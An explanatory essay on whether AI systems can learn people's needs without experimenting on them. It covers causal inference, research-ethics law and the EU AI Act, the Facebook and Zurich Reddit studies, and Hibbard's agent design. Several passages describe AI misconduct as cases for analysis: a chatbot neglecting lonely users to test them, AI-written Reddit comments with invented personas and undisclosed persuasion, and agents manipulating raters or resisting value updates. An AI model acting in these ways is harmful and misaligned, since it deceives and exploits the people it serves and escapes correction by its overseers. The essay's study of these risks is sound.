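# How an AI system can learn what people need when it may not experiment on them

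## Why an AI would want to test on people, and what it loses if it may not

Software now makes many decisions about people, such as which patient gets a reminder, which post appears at the top of a feed, and how a chatbot answers someone who writes that they feel alone. To choose well, the system has to predict how each possible action would affect the person. Scientists usually get such predictions from experiments. Here, an experiment means deliberately changing what happens to someone in order to learn from the result. Drug trials are experiments, and so are the comparisons of two page designs that websites run on their visitors. But experiments can hurt the people in them, and many people would object to being test subjects for a machine. So AI researchers, statisticians and philosophers have asked, in different ways, how much an AI system could learn about people's needs without experiments.

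### Exploration

Much of the reason an AI would want to test on people comes from how machines learn to act. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. Suppose it can send a lonely person message A, which helps half of those who get it, or message B, which helps 60%. It sends each once, and by chance only A helps. A program that always picks the action with the better results so far will now send A forever, because B's score is zero and can't change unless the program sends B again.

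The remedy is exploration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of research problems, uses the word for actions that look worse than the best known option but teach the system something about its surroundings. The simplest way to explore is to occasionally pick an action at random.

An AI system also has more to find out than a human newcomer would. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes human empathy partly to people's ability to use their own brains as models of other people's. An AI has no human brain to use this way, so it must learn from external evidence that a stubbed toe hurts. Today's language models start with some of this knowledge, because they absorb an enormous amount of written testimony about human experience before they meet any users. But that testimony, like other records,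 can mislead about what an action would do.

Robotics has a worked-out version of the urge to test. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes a planner for self-driving cars that scores each manoeuvre by

R + λ · (H(b) − E[H(b′)]).

R is the reward the car expects from the manoeuvre itself. H(b) is the car's uncertainty about the other driver's style, and E[H(b′)] is the uncertainty it expects to have after seeing the driver react. The bracket is the information the car expects to gain, and λ sets how much reward it will give up to get it. Under this formula, the car ran small experiments on nearby drivers. It nudged toward another driver's lane, because an attentive driver would brake and a distracted one would carry on, and it inched forward at a four-way stop for the same reason.

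Testing people does seem to help. In a driving simulation in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), an agent that probed the human driver did better than one that only watched, though the simulation assumed that the human's way of driving stays fixed. AI systems have also begun to run formal studies. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) reports on a system that conceived, ran and analysed an online psychology experiment with 288 people in about 17 hours of running time, not counting data collection.

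An exploring system, by definition, takes actions whose consequences it doesn't yet understand. A bad action in an Atari game loses some points, but the harm to people has no such limit. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out that random exploration carries no guarantee of safety while the system is still learning. Planned exploration could be worse, because consistently following a bad plan can do more damage than a single bad random action. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) raises the extreme possibility that a superintelligent system might torture or kill people to understand them better, though this is speculation about systems nobody has built. Milder experiments don't require superintelligence. For example, a companion chatbot could ignore some lonely users for a day to find out whether this makes them write more.

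### What records leave out

If a rule forbids all this, the system can still study what has already happened, but it can't learn the same things by watching as by acting. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes the standard scheme, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing is enough to learn how likely a disease is given a symptom. Whether an aspirin would cure my headache is a question about doing, and whether it was the aspirin that cured yesterday's headache is a question about imagining. P(y | x) is the chance of outcome y among people who in fact got x, while P(y | do(x)) is the chance of y if somebody stepped in and gave them x. A system that has to choose actions needs the second number, but records supply the first.

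The two can be far apart. Suppose volunteers look after 1,000 people, 500 of them lonely. The volunteers worry most about the lonely people, so they send check-in messages to 400 of them and to 100 of the others. Later, someone counts how many people feel better.

| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people | 160 of 400 improved (40%) | 30 of 100 improved (30%) |
| Others | 80 of 100 improved (80%) | 280 of 400 improved (70%) |
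| Everyone | 240 of 500 improved (48%) | 310 of 500 improved (62%) |

The messages help both the lonely and the others by 10 points. They look harmful in the bottom row, where people who got them improved less often, by 14 points, because most of the messages went to people who were less likely to improve anyway. Loneliness here is a confounder, a factor that affects both who received the treatment and how they fared.

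If the volunteers recorded who was lonely, an analyst can correct the error by comparing people with and without messages separately among the lonely and among everyone else. Half the population is lonely, so sending messages to everyone would give an improvement rate of 60% (the average of 40% and 80%), and sending them to nobody would give 50%. This correction requires each group to include both people who received messages and people who didn't. If the volunteers had written to all 500 lonely people, the records would contain no lonely people without messages to compare them with.

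If nobody wrote it down, only the bottom row survives, and no analysis of these records can recover the answer. The same row would also appear if the volunteers had drawn names from a hat and the messages had harmed people. By itself, the bottom row is consistent with any effect from a loss of 57 points to a gain of 43. (At best, all 500 people without messages would have improved with them, giving 740 out of 1,000, while only the 310 known cases would have improved without. At worst, the figures would be 240 with messages and 810 without.) Adding a million people in the same proportions would not narrow that range. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that even an unlimited amount of this data could not single out the right answer.

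This problem isn't limited to the example. As *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts, Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all causal models, observation alone doesn't determine the effects of interventions. Records are still useful, but an analyst has to add an assumption from elsewhere, such as "nothing besides loneliness influenced both the volunteers' choices and the outcomes", and the records can't confirm it. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) concludes that an AI system trained only to predict observations need not become competent about interventions, at least in worst-case families of problems. It is less clear from theory how much this limits language models, since their training text includes many reports of experiments.

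Random assignment would have avoided this problem. If a coin toss had decided which of the 1,000 people got messages, each group would have had roughly 250 lonely people and 250 others. About 300 of the 500 with messages would have improved, against 250 of the 500 without, so the 10-point benefit would show in the raw totals. Nobody would need to have recorded loneliness, or even thought of it, because a coin toss has nothing to do with who is lonely. The estimate would still vary by chance, falling within about 6 points of the true benefit in 19 trials out of 20. A bigger trial would reduce that error, but collecting more confounded records wouldn't remove the confounding.

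### How badly records mislead in practice

Hidden confounders can badly distort estimates even when a platform records a great deal about its users. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook, where random assignment gave the true effect of the ads. The researchers then tried to estimate the same effects without random assignment, by comparing people who saw the ads with people who didn't, using over 5,000 recorded features per user. For outcomes such as page views, the experiments gave a median lift of 29%, meaning that the ads raised the rate of that outcome by 29%. The better of two statistical methods gave 83%. For purchases, the figures were 5% and 24%.

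Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook decides who sees an ad through a rapid series of auctions, and ad platforms typically don't keep the details that decided each one. An AI system that makes its own choices about people could log everything that went into each choice, so the confounder would be recorded. But such logs help only where the system treated similar people differently, and a system that always does what it thinks best seldom does that.

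Researchers have now studied loneliness both ways, with chatbots in place of the volunteers' messages. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the records approach, surveying 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, and less time spent with other people in person accounted for most of the link. The analysis adjusted for well-being at the start, but the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so people whose social lives were shrinking may have turned to the chatbot.

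In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant difference in loneliness or social health between the groups. This result is compatible with the survey, whose associations were only a few hundredths of a standard deviation. A trial that 155 people finished would very likely miss an effect that small, and three weeks is also much shorter than a year. For now, neither study can settle whether a system should encourage a lonely user to keep chatting, because the trial was too short and the survey doesn't show what caused the associations.

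A single study can contain both kinds of evidence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned the mode (text or one of two voices) and the type of conversation, but let people decide how long to talk. Those who talked longer were lonelier at the end, even after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start. Because the researchers didn't assign how long people talked, the study can't show whether longer conversations made people lonelier or people who were growing lonelier talked longer.

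### Three readings of the ban

What an AI system loses depends on what the rule forbids. The strictest reading is that the system may not act on people at all. This is hard to state, since anything a person reads affects that person. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than people who chose their own, and people who used either voice ended slightly less lonely than people who used text, once the analysis held time spent constant. Silence has effects too. In the invented example, withholding the messages leaves people 10 points worse off. Taken literally, the rule would allow the system only to do nothing, and would also forbid that because doing nothing affects people.

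So a workable rule has to go by purpose, as legal definitions of research do, and forbid only actions the system takes in order to learn. For Dragan's car, that would mean setting λ to zero. But the car would still see how other drivers react when it merges or brakes. Whoever writes the rule must then decide whether the car may learn from those reactions. If it may, a system could favor useful actions that also happen to be informative. Outsiders would find that loophole hard to close.

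A second reading forbids tests without consent. *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias* (2018) recounts that Facebook has run many experiments on its users, often without their knowledge, including some on mood and voting. Those run without consent would have to stop, but the Replika trial could go ahead because its participants agreed to take part. The loss is moderate, because volunteers may differ from everyone else and people who know they are being studied may behave differently. To avoid this change in behavior, Guingrich and Graziano waited until the end to ask for participants' chat logs. People who know that a robot is learning from them also start to teach it, and they exaggerate.

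On the third reading, the system may run tests as long as they don't risk harm. Comparing two friendly wordings of a message would presumably be allowed. But someone has to predict the harm beforehand, and often the test was needed to make that prediction. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), a theoretical paper on exploration in dangerous environments, lists some cautious policies, including taking only actions that probably let the system return to its earlier state. That policy is better suited to flying a helicopter than to maintaining a friendship, because a person can't unread a cruel message. Even the coin-toss trial of check-in messages harmed some people, in a sense, because about 50 of the 500 people without messages would have improved with them, though nobody could have known that before the trial.

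### Four substitutes

Researchers can replace some or all live tests on people with four main alternatives. The first is records of what people did, said or experienced, which an AI system can use to imitate good decisions or estimate how well a different rule would have worked. The second is asking people what they want or how they would react to a situation the system describes. The third is simulated people, which are language models prompted or trained to answer as a person would, so the system can run an awkward experiment on a program. The fourth is emulated minds, which so far exist only in proposals. They would reproduce a particular person's thinking in a computation closely enough that the system could consult the copy instead of the person.

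## Rules on experiments with people, and how far they bind AI systems

Rules about experiments on people are much older than AI, and most of them come from medicine. They bind doctors, universities and companies, so whether they restrain an AI system depends on who runs it and why. Some newer rules address AI directly, but they mainly cover testing a system before it is sold, and don't cover most of what it might later try on its users.

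### Codes of research ethics

After the Second World War, American judges at Nuremberg tried Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Their judgment included ten principles for experiments on people, which became *The Nuremberg Code* (1947). The first principle makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Consent counts only if nobody forces or deceives the person, and the person knows the experiment's purpose, length and methods. Other principles allow subjects to quit and require the experimenter to stop if injury or death looks likely.

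The Code also allows an experiment only if it is expected to produce useful results that no other method could. Under this rule, an AI system could experiment on people only when substitutes such as records or surveys were not good enough to answer the question. But someone would have to know whether a substitute gave the right answer, and finding out can also take experiments, as it did with Facebook's advertising records.

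The main international code for medical research is the *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), which the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, adopted in 1964 and last revised in October 2024. Under the code, researchers must get an ethics committee's approval before they start, the importance of the study must outweigh its risks and burdens, and participants must freely give informed consent. The latest revision treats consent as an ongoing process, according to Practical Neurology's *Updated World Medical Association Declaration of Helsinki for Medical Research Ethics Released* (2024). If a chatbot talks to the same person for months, consent given at the start wouldn't automatically cover what it tries later.

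The Declaration also covers medical research on identifiable human data. So a team that had an AI system study identifiable patient records, to avoid experimenting on patients, would still need ethical review. However, the Declaration isn't a law. The World Medical Association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki* presents it as guidance, and it gets its force from national laws, ethics committees and journals that reject studies that don't follow it.

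The United States has a binding regulation, the Common Rule, which many federal agencies share. It requires a committee called an institutional review board to approve a study, and researchers must normally obtain informed consent. The board can waive consent if the study poses minimal risk and the researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver. Some low-risk work, including many surveys, is exempt from most of the requirements.

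### Why most product tests fall outside the Common Rule

The Common Rule applies only to research, which it defines narrowly. The work must be "a systematic investigation, including research development, testing, and evaluation", and it must be "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge" (Michigan State University, *Defining Research with Human Subjects*).

Product tests often meet the first half of this definition. An online shop that shows a green button to half its visitors and a blue button to the rest is investigating systematically. But the shop wants to know which button sells more on its own site. Millersville University's *Does my project meet the Federal definition of research?* describes generalizable knowledge as information that should expand what a scientific discipline or other scholarly field knows, and few people would say the shop's result does that.

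Funding matters too. The rules in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018) concern research that a federal department or agency conducts or supports. A company that pays for its own experiments therefore usually falls outside them, even if it plans to publish the results. (Drug and device trials have separate rules.)

In the invented trial described earlier, a coin toss decides which of 1,000 people get check-in messages. A university team with a federal grant, running the trial to learn about loneliness, would need a review board's approval. A company running the same trial to decide whether to keep the feature would generally need no approval under the Common Rule. The 500 people without messages would be equally badly off in both cases. The two trials are treated differently because of how the experimenters plan to use the results, and the risk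 to participants is considered only once a trial counts as research.

An AI system that experiments to serve one user better is even further from the Common Rule's definition of research. Suppose a chatbot tries a blunt tone with someone on Monday and a gentle one on Tuesday, then keeps whichever got the better response. It has learned something about one person, and nobody meant to contribute to science. This wouldn't meet the definition, but a ban on acting in order to learn would forbid it.

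### The EU's rules for testing AI systems

Articles 60 and 61 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set rules specifically for testing AI systems on people. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets credit. A company may test such a system in real-world conditions before selling it or putting it into service, if it meets a list of requirements.

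The company must first send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products, in the country where the test will happen. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law doesn't allow approval by silence. The company must still undergo any ethical review that other laws require. It must also register the test in an EU database, part of which is closed to the public.

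The company must obtain informed consent before the test begins. It must tell participants clearly what the test is for, how long they will take part, what inconvenience to expect and how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed. Participants can refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it. Anyone who leaves can demand that the company delete their personal data immediately. Leaving doesn't affect what the company has already done.

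As an exception, the police may run a test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that neither the test nor its outcome has a negative effect on the participants and that the police delete the participants' data afterwards. This exception has the same problem as any rule that allows only harmless tests.

A test may last no longer than it needs to, and at most six months. The company can extend it by another six months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test throughout. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and fix the problem at once, or else suspend or end the test. The company is also liable for any damage under the usual laws.

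Finally, the company must be able to effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. For example, an employer can invite an applicant whom the system wrongly rejected to an interview. But the condition covers only the system's outputs, not their effects on people, and a person can be hurt by a chatbot's cruel advice even if they disregard it.

These conditions are fairly strict, but they wouldn't apply to most of the experiments an AI system might run on its users. They govern tests before a system goes on the market, so Article 60 doesn't cover a company comparing two versions of a product already on sale. Most companion chatbots and social media feeds also don't count as high-risk. A separate part of the Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. That ban can apply to these products, but it still allows many experiments that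 are merely unpleasant.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It left Article 61 and its consent requirements unchanged, but extended Article 60 to high-risk AI in a group of regulated products that includes medical devices.

A new Article 60a lets member states permit real-world tests of AI in another group of products, including cars and aircraft. A state that wants such tests must write its own framework and notify the European Commission. The company and the national authority must agree on a testing plan. Article 60's conditions on consent, the time limit, human oversight and the right to withdraw carry over, but its condition on reversing the system's decisions does not, probably because it makes little sense for actions such as a car's emergency stop, which cannot be reversed.

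Consent also protects fewer of the people involved when the product is a car. A passenger can read the information sheet before agreeing to ride in a test car. But the car might also nudge toward a driver in the next lane to test their reaction, as Dragan's car did, and that driver has no chance to read the sheet first.

Companies can also test inside a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises the development of a new system for a limited time. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is not fined under the Act, but remains liable for harm to others. The Omnibus gives member states until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running.

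### Two experiments without consent

The best-known dispute over an experiment on internet users concerns Facebook. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether emotions spread between people who only read each other's posts. They changed what 689,003 users saw for a week in January 2012. Facebook's software hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some posts containing negative words from another. For comparison groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random. The researchers used software to count the emotional words in the users' own posts.

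*Emotional Contagion*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, reports that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, while people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The effects were tiny. Hiding positive posts led people to write about one fewer positive word per thousand words, a difference too small to detect without an enormous sample. Random assignment makes it credible that the change in the feed caused the change in the words. It is less clear that anyone felt worse, because people may match the tone of what they read without sharing the mood.

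The reaction was much larger than the effect. According to *Bit by Bit*, critics objected mainly because users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms of service and because no third party had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. The review board at Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that the study didn't fall under its programme. Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes, and Hancock had only had access to the results.

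In its *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, PNAS, which had published the study, acknowledged questions about informed consent and users' opportunity to opt out. The editors noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, and they didn't retract the paper. So an experiment on hundreds of thousands of people appeared in a scientific journal as a contribution to general knowledge without ever having counted as research that needs a board's approval.

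The second dispute involved AI more directly. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write more than 1,700 comments there and posted them from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI-written comments.

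The researchers compared three kinds of comment. Some responded only to the post. Others were personalised using a second model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier posts. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. Some comments included invented life stories. In one, the model posed as a male rape victim, and in another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

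The researchers reported in a draft paper that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones did. This would be an important finding, but the draft had not passed peer review, and they later decided not to publish it. They argued that participants had to be unaware of the study, because readers would have responded differently if warned that a comment came from an AI. That is probably true, but it is also true of many experiments that an AI system might run. If it were enough to justify going without consent, the consent requirement would rarely stop an experiment.

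Unlike Facebook, the Zurich team had consulted an ethics committee beforehand. The committee called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But this advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling participants or following the forum's rules. The forum's moderators also objected that the team had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee.

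After the moderators complained, the university's ethics commission issued a formal warning to the lead researcher. But it judged the risks minimal and thought suppressing publication would be disproportionate to the value of the findings. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and threatened legal action. The university announced stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before studies begin. Nobody outside had a real chance to object to the Facebook experiment in advance. A committee did object to the Zurich experiment beforehand, but it had no power to enforce its advice.

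### An AI experimenter that had approval

AI systems can already take part in research with human participants under ordinary ethics review. *Closing the empirical loop*, first circulated as *Virtuous Machines* (2025), describes an AI system from the Australian company Explore Science that designed studies of visual memory, the ability to rotate shapes mentally and the vividness of mental images. The Bellberry Human Research Ethics Committee in Australia approved the studies.

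People still did much of the work that mattered for safety. The researchers chose the available tasks, partly to stay within the ethical approval, and gave the system a finished web experiment that already included the participant information and consent form. The system came up with hypotheses, calculated how many people it needed and wrote the code that set up a study on Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research. It could have launched the study with one more command, but people checked the settings and launched it by hand. Two experimenters monitored messages from participants during data collection, and the system never had access to participants' names or other identifying details.

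The system can fairly be called autonomous in its scientific reasoning, but less so in its treatment of people. It could only give participants tasks from a list that people had drawn up. This made the ethics committee's job much easier, because a committee can judge whether a memory test is safe but would have trouble approving in advance any task the system might invent.

The arrangement also limited what the system could learn. It produced three studies, but only the first collected new data, and the other two used the same data to test different hypotheses. The system calculated that the third study needed 566 participants, but only 277 supplied usable data. That study found only negligible links between memory precision and spatial reasoning, which is weaker evidence of no link than a full sample would have given. Running costs were about $114 per project, while payments to participants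 were about $4,500, so there is a financial reason to look for substitutes for experiments even without a rule against them.

In a newer system, *AUTO-PSYCH* (2026), AI agents propose theories about how people judge which sequences of coin flips look more random, test them through online surveys, and revise them. Across three series of experiments with people, its theories fit the data better than ones generated from the scientific literature. This shows that an AI system can learn something new about people from experiments that hardly anyone would mind. But because the questions were so harmless, we can conclude little about whether the same approach would be acceptable for studying loneliness or grief.

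### What developers tell their models

Most AI systems that talk to the public operate under rules from their developers. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI has published several editions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Neither the constitution nor the 2025 editions of the Model Spec have a specific rule on whether a model may experiment on its users, but both have rules that would stop some experiments.

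Anthropic's closest rule is about manipulation. Claude should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses. Under the constitution's test, something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. A companion chatbot that ignored lonely users for a day to see whether they wrote more would clearly fail this test. A chatbot that tried two friendly ways of explaining fractions would pass, since it could tell the student what it was doing without spoiling anything. Although the rule was written about persuasion and deception, it therefore separates most harmful experiments from most harmless ones.

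OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the motive for experimenting more directly. It bars the model from pursuing goals of its own, such as accumulating data, beyond those that follow from its instructions. It also bars the model from steering users toward an agenda of its own. A model that probed people only to understand them better would break these rules. But a model that tried different explanations because a user asked for help with fractions would arguably be doing what the user wanted.

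Both documents govern the model's conduct, but the company can still experiment. Suppose a developer randomly gives half its users a warmer version of a chatbot and compares how long people stay. Each version could follow every rule in both documents, because the developer runs the experiment. Training on live users' feedback raises the same problem.

### The case against a broad ban

A ban on all experiments on users who haven't agreed to them would cover the many experiments that consent rules miss. The best argument against such a ban is that companies and governments change things for people all the time without testing them. The ban wouldn't stop those changes, but it would make it harder to find out whether they did any good.

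People seem to dislike experiments that compare two policies even when they find both policies acceptable. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent infections. Some participants read that the director printed the steps on doctors' badges, and others that the director hung them on posters. A third group read that the director randomly assigned patients to one method or the other to find out which worked better. Participants judged the experiment less appropriate than either policy alone. The studies found the same pattern in several areas, including healthcare, self-driving cars and poverty reduction.

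Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) dispute how general this aversion is. In *Critical Condition*, they found that people objected to a corporate experiment about as much as they objected to its worst condition. If this is right, people mostly dislike bad treatment, and calling it an experiment adds little to their objection. Each finding may hold for different kinds of scenario. Either way, Meyer's results describe what people think, and people can have good reasons for treating an experiment differently from a policy.

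Even so, the check-in messages show how forbidding a trial while allowing a full rollout could harm people without protecting anyone. Suppose that, contrary to the original example, the messages make people 10 percentage points less likely to improve. If a company sends them to all 1,000 people, about 100 who would have improved won't, and the company may never find out. If it sends them to a random half, about 50 people are harmed in this way, and the company can see the harm and stop.

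Defenders of consent can reply that an experiment uses people in a way that a policy doesn't. A director who puts up posters presumably thinks they will help the patients treated there, while a director who randomises is partly using today's patients to learn something intended to help later ones. Patients might be happy to help, but it seems reasonable to ask them. Meyer could answer that the poster director doesn't ask anyone either, and that choosing out of ignorance is no more respectful than choosing by coin toss. I think this answer works when the options are ordinary and nobody has a good reason to prefer one, but not when the experimenter expects one option to be worse.

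That second case is common for an AI system that explores. Such a system gives one person help that it rates as second best so that it can help somebody else better. Meyer's scenarios don't cover this, and it is hard to see what could justify it except the person's agreement.

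## Hibbard's agent that learns about people before it may act

One way to keep a powerful AI system from experimenting on people is to forbid it to act until it has learned what they want. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed such a design in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012). The design is a mathematical definition, not a working system, but it specifies where the system's knowledge about people would come from.

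Hibbard started from a circular problem. A safe AI needs to know what people value, but he thought only a powerful AI could learn this, because people can't write their values down accurately. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a book that expands on the paper, he describes experiments in which men chose the face they preferred from two photographs. The experimenters sometimes handed them the photo they had rejected, and many of the men readily explained why they had chosen it. Hibbard also notes that translation software worked better when it learned from large samples of text than when it followed rules written by linguists. He hoped that a program could learn human values statistically too.

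### An agent that only watches

The design splits the AI into two agents. An observing agent first watches people for as long as its designers decide, then produces a model of the world that includes a model of each person. An acting agent takes over only after that, and it uses the model to predict what people would want.

The observing agent needs to see how people react to an AI so that its model includes those reactions, but it may not act on people itself. Hibbard therefore uses many "surrogate" agents, which are safe AI systems of human-level ability, to talk with people and show them things. The surrogates work independently of the observing agent and of each other. In the book, each surrogate deals with just one person, so none can model society as a whole.

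The surrogates' actions and the observations that follow them make up a history, h₀. From this history the observing agent computes

λ(h₀) := argmax_{q ∈ Q} P(h₀ | q) · ρ(q).

This is equation 6 in the paper. Q is the set of all programs that could model the world, written in a language that allows chance but only finite memory, and q is any one of them. P(h₀ | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h₀, given the surrogates' actions. ρ(q) is the plausibility of q before the agent has seen anything. Hibbard sets it to 4^(−|q|), where |q| is the length of the program in bits, so shorter programs start out more plausible. "Argmax" picks the program with the largest product of P(h₀ | q) and ρ(q), and λ(h₀) is that program.

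Suppose a surrogate tells someone ten jokes in the morning and ten in the evening, and the person laughs at all the evening jokes and none of the morning ones. A program in which the person laughs at random half the time gives this history a probability of about one in a million. A program in which they laugh only in the evening gives it a probability of 1, but is longer. Each extra bit divides ρ(q) by 4, so the agent prefers the evening program if it is less than 10 bits longer than the random one. After 40 jokes with the same pattern, the limit would be 20 bits. The agent accepts more complicated theories about people as the evidence grows.

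Hibbard proves that this computation always ends. One of the programs in Q stores the whole history in a table and replays it. This program gives the history a probability of 1, so if the program is n bits long, its score is 4^(−n). Any program longer than n bits must score less, so the agent only has to check programs of up to n bits.

The paper's Proposition 2 states that the observing agent will report λ(h₀) accurately and will not grab resources or disable people who might stop it. Several researchers had argued that an AI with almost any goal would find reasons to do these things. The observing agent maximises only the product in equation 6, which depends only on h₀ and q. The history is already over when the agent computes its report, so no report can change it, and a misleading one wouldn't raise the score. The agent also makes no predictions about what people will do with its report,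 so it can't choose a report for its effects.

The proof is short because Hibbard has removed everything that would let the agent plan. "Accurately" means only that the agent reports the program that actually scores best, and that program can still be wrong about people.

### Ratings from modelled people

The acting agent predicts which futures its actions could lead to and scores each one. There are far too many futures for real people to rate, so the agent uses its models of people to predict the ratings they would give, from 0 to 1.

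In the simplest version, equation 9, the agent runs the model forward to a future state z′ and asks the modelled person there how good their recent experience has been. Because the model involves chance, the person might answer in different ways, and the agent takes an average:

rating = Σ P(z″ | z′) · w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z′).

Each z″ is one way the model can continue from z′ until the person answers, P(z″ | z′) is its probability, and w(z″) is the rating the person gives. The sums run over all such continuations. Dividing by the total probability of an answer corrects for runs in which the person doesn't answer in time. If someone has a 40% chance of answering 0.1, a 40% chance of answering 0.3 and a 20% chance of not answering, their average rating is (0.04 + 0.12) / 0.8 = 0.2.

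The trouble with equation 9, as Hibbard notes, is that the agent could raise the ratings by changing the people who give them. So equation 10 takes the answers from a different moment:

rating = Σ P(z″ | z₀) · w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z₀).

Here z₀ is a state of the model at the end of the observing stage. The agent lets the modelled person, as they were then, explore the future z′ through images and sound before rating it. Because the values used for rating are fixed at that point, nothing the agent later does to people can change the ratings.

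Equation 12 combines everyone's ratings into one score for the future:

u₀(h′, z′) := Σ_{d ∈ D} f(u_d(h₀)(h_d(z′))) / |D|.

D is the set of people alive when the acting agent starts, and |D| is how many there are. h′ is the history of actions and observations that leads to z′, and h_d(z′) is the part of that future that person d lives through. u_d(h₀)(…) is d's frozen rating of that part, averaged over the states the model might have been in at the end of the observing stage. The function f always rises but gets flatter, so raising a low rating adds more to the score than raising a high one by the same amount.

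In the book, Hibbard presents f as a compromise with the philosopher John Rawls's view that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. An agent that considered only the lowest rating would ignore everyone else, and could get stuck trying to please a single person whom nothing satisfies.

For example, suppose there are two modelled people, Ana and Ben, and two possible futures. In the first, the AI gives everybody an extremely engaging chatbot, and Ben gradually stops seeing his friends. In the second, the AI arranges weekly visits between neighbours. Let f(x) = x(3 − x)/2, which is one of many functions with the right shape.

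| | Chatbots | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's rating | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Ben's rating | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Plain average | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Average after applying f | 0.6125 | 0.625 |

The plain average is higher for the chatbots, but f makes the agent choose the visits because Ben is so unhappy with the chatbots. Now suppose the chatbot would also change Ben, so that a year later he would rate his life at 0.9. Under equation 9, the chatbots would score much higher than the visits, but under equation 10 the agent has to use the rating Ben gives that life today, which is 0.2.

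Hibbard also freezes the list of people, because an agent could otherwise raise the average rating by creating people who are easy to please. If someone on the list dies, Hibbard counts their rating as 0, because dropping them from the average would give the agent a reason to kill people with low ratings.

### Updating the frozen values

Freezing values prevents manipulation, but the AI will eventually serve values people no longer hold. Hibbard asks whether we would want today's world to be run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and concludes that the acting agent must periodically relearn what people want. But an agent that maximises today's ratings has a reason to prevent an update that would make it pursue something else tomorrow.

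A later chapter of the book therefore lets the values change at every step and tries to filter out manipulation instead. For each past action, the agent compares how people as they were before the action would rate the events that followed it with how people at later times would rate them. Under the strictest version of the rule, an action counts as worth nothing if the later ratings are ever higher.

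This rule would stop the agent from training Ben to love his chatbot. But it could also rule out treating someone's depression, because the patient might afterwards take more pleasure in the same events. Comparing people before and after an action also can't show that the action caused the change. People's tastes shift for many reasons, so the rule can reject an action because of a change that would have happened anyway.

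The same chapter adds a training period in which designers force the acting agent to take certain actions, including random choices and attempts to improve itself, so that it can learn how those actions affect its score. The agent is already acting in the world at that point, and its score depends on how people rate what happens. So the design again includes experiments on people, though the designers order them.

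### What the surrogates have to do

Even without that training period, the design still involves experiments on people, but the surrogates carry them out. Each surrogate may act only to help the person it talks to, but the designers run the observing stage to learn from it, and the people in it are exposed to whatever the surrogates do. Hibbard admits that the design is "intrusive and manipulative", though he thinks this is likely with any superhuman AI. In the book he suggests that people could consent to being modelled in return for having their values count.

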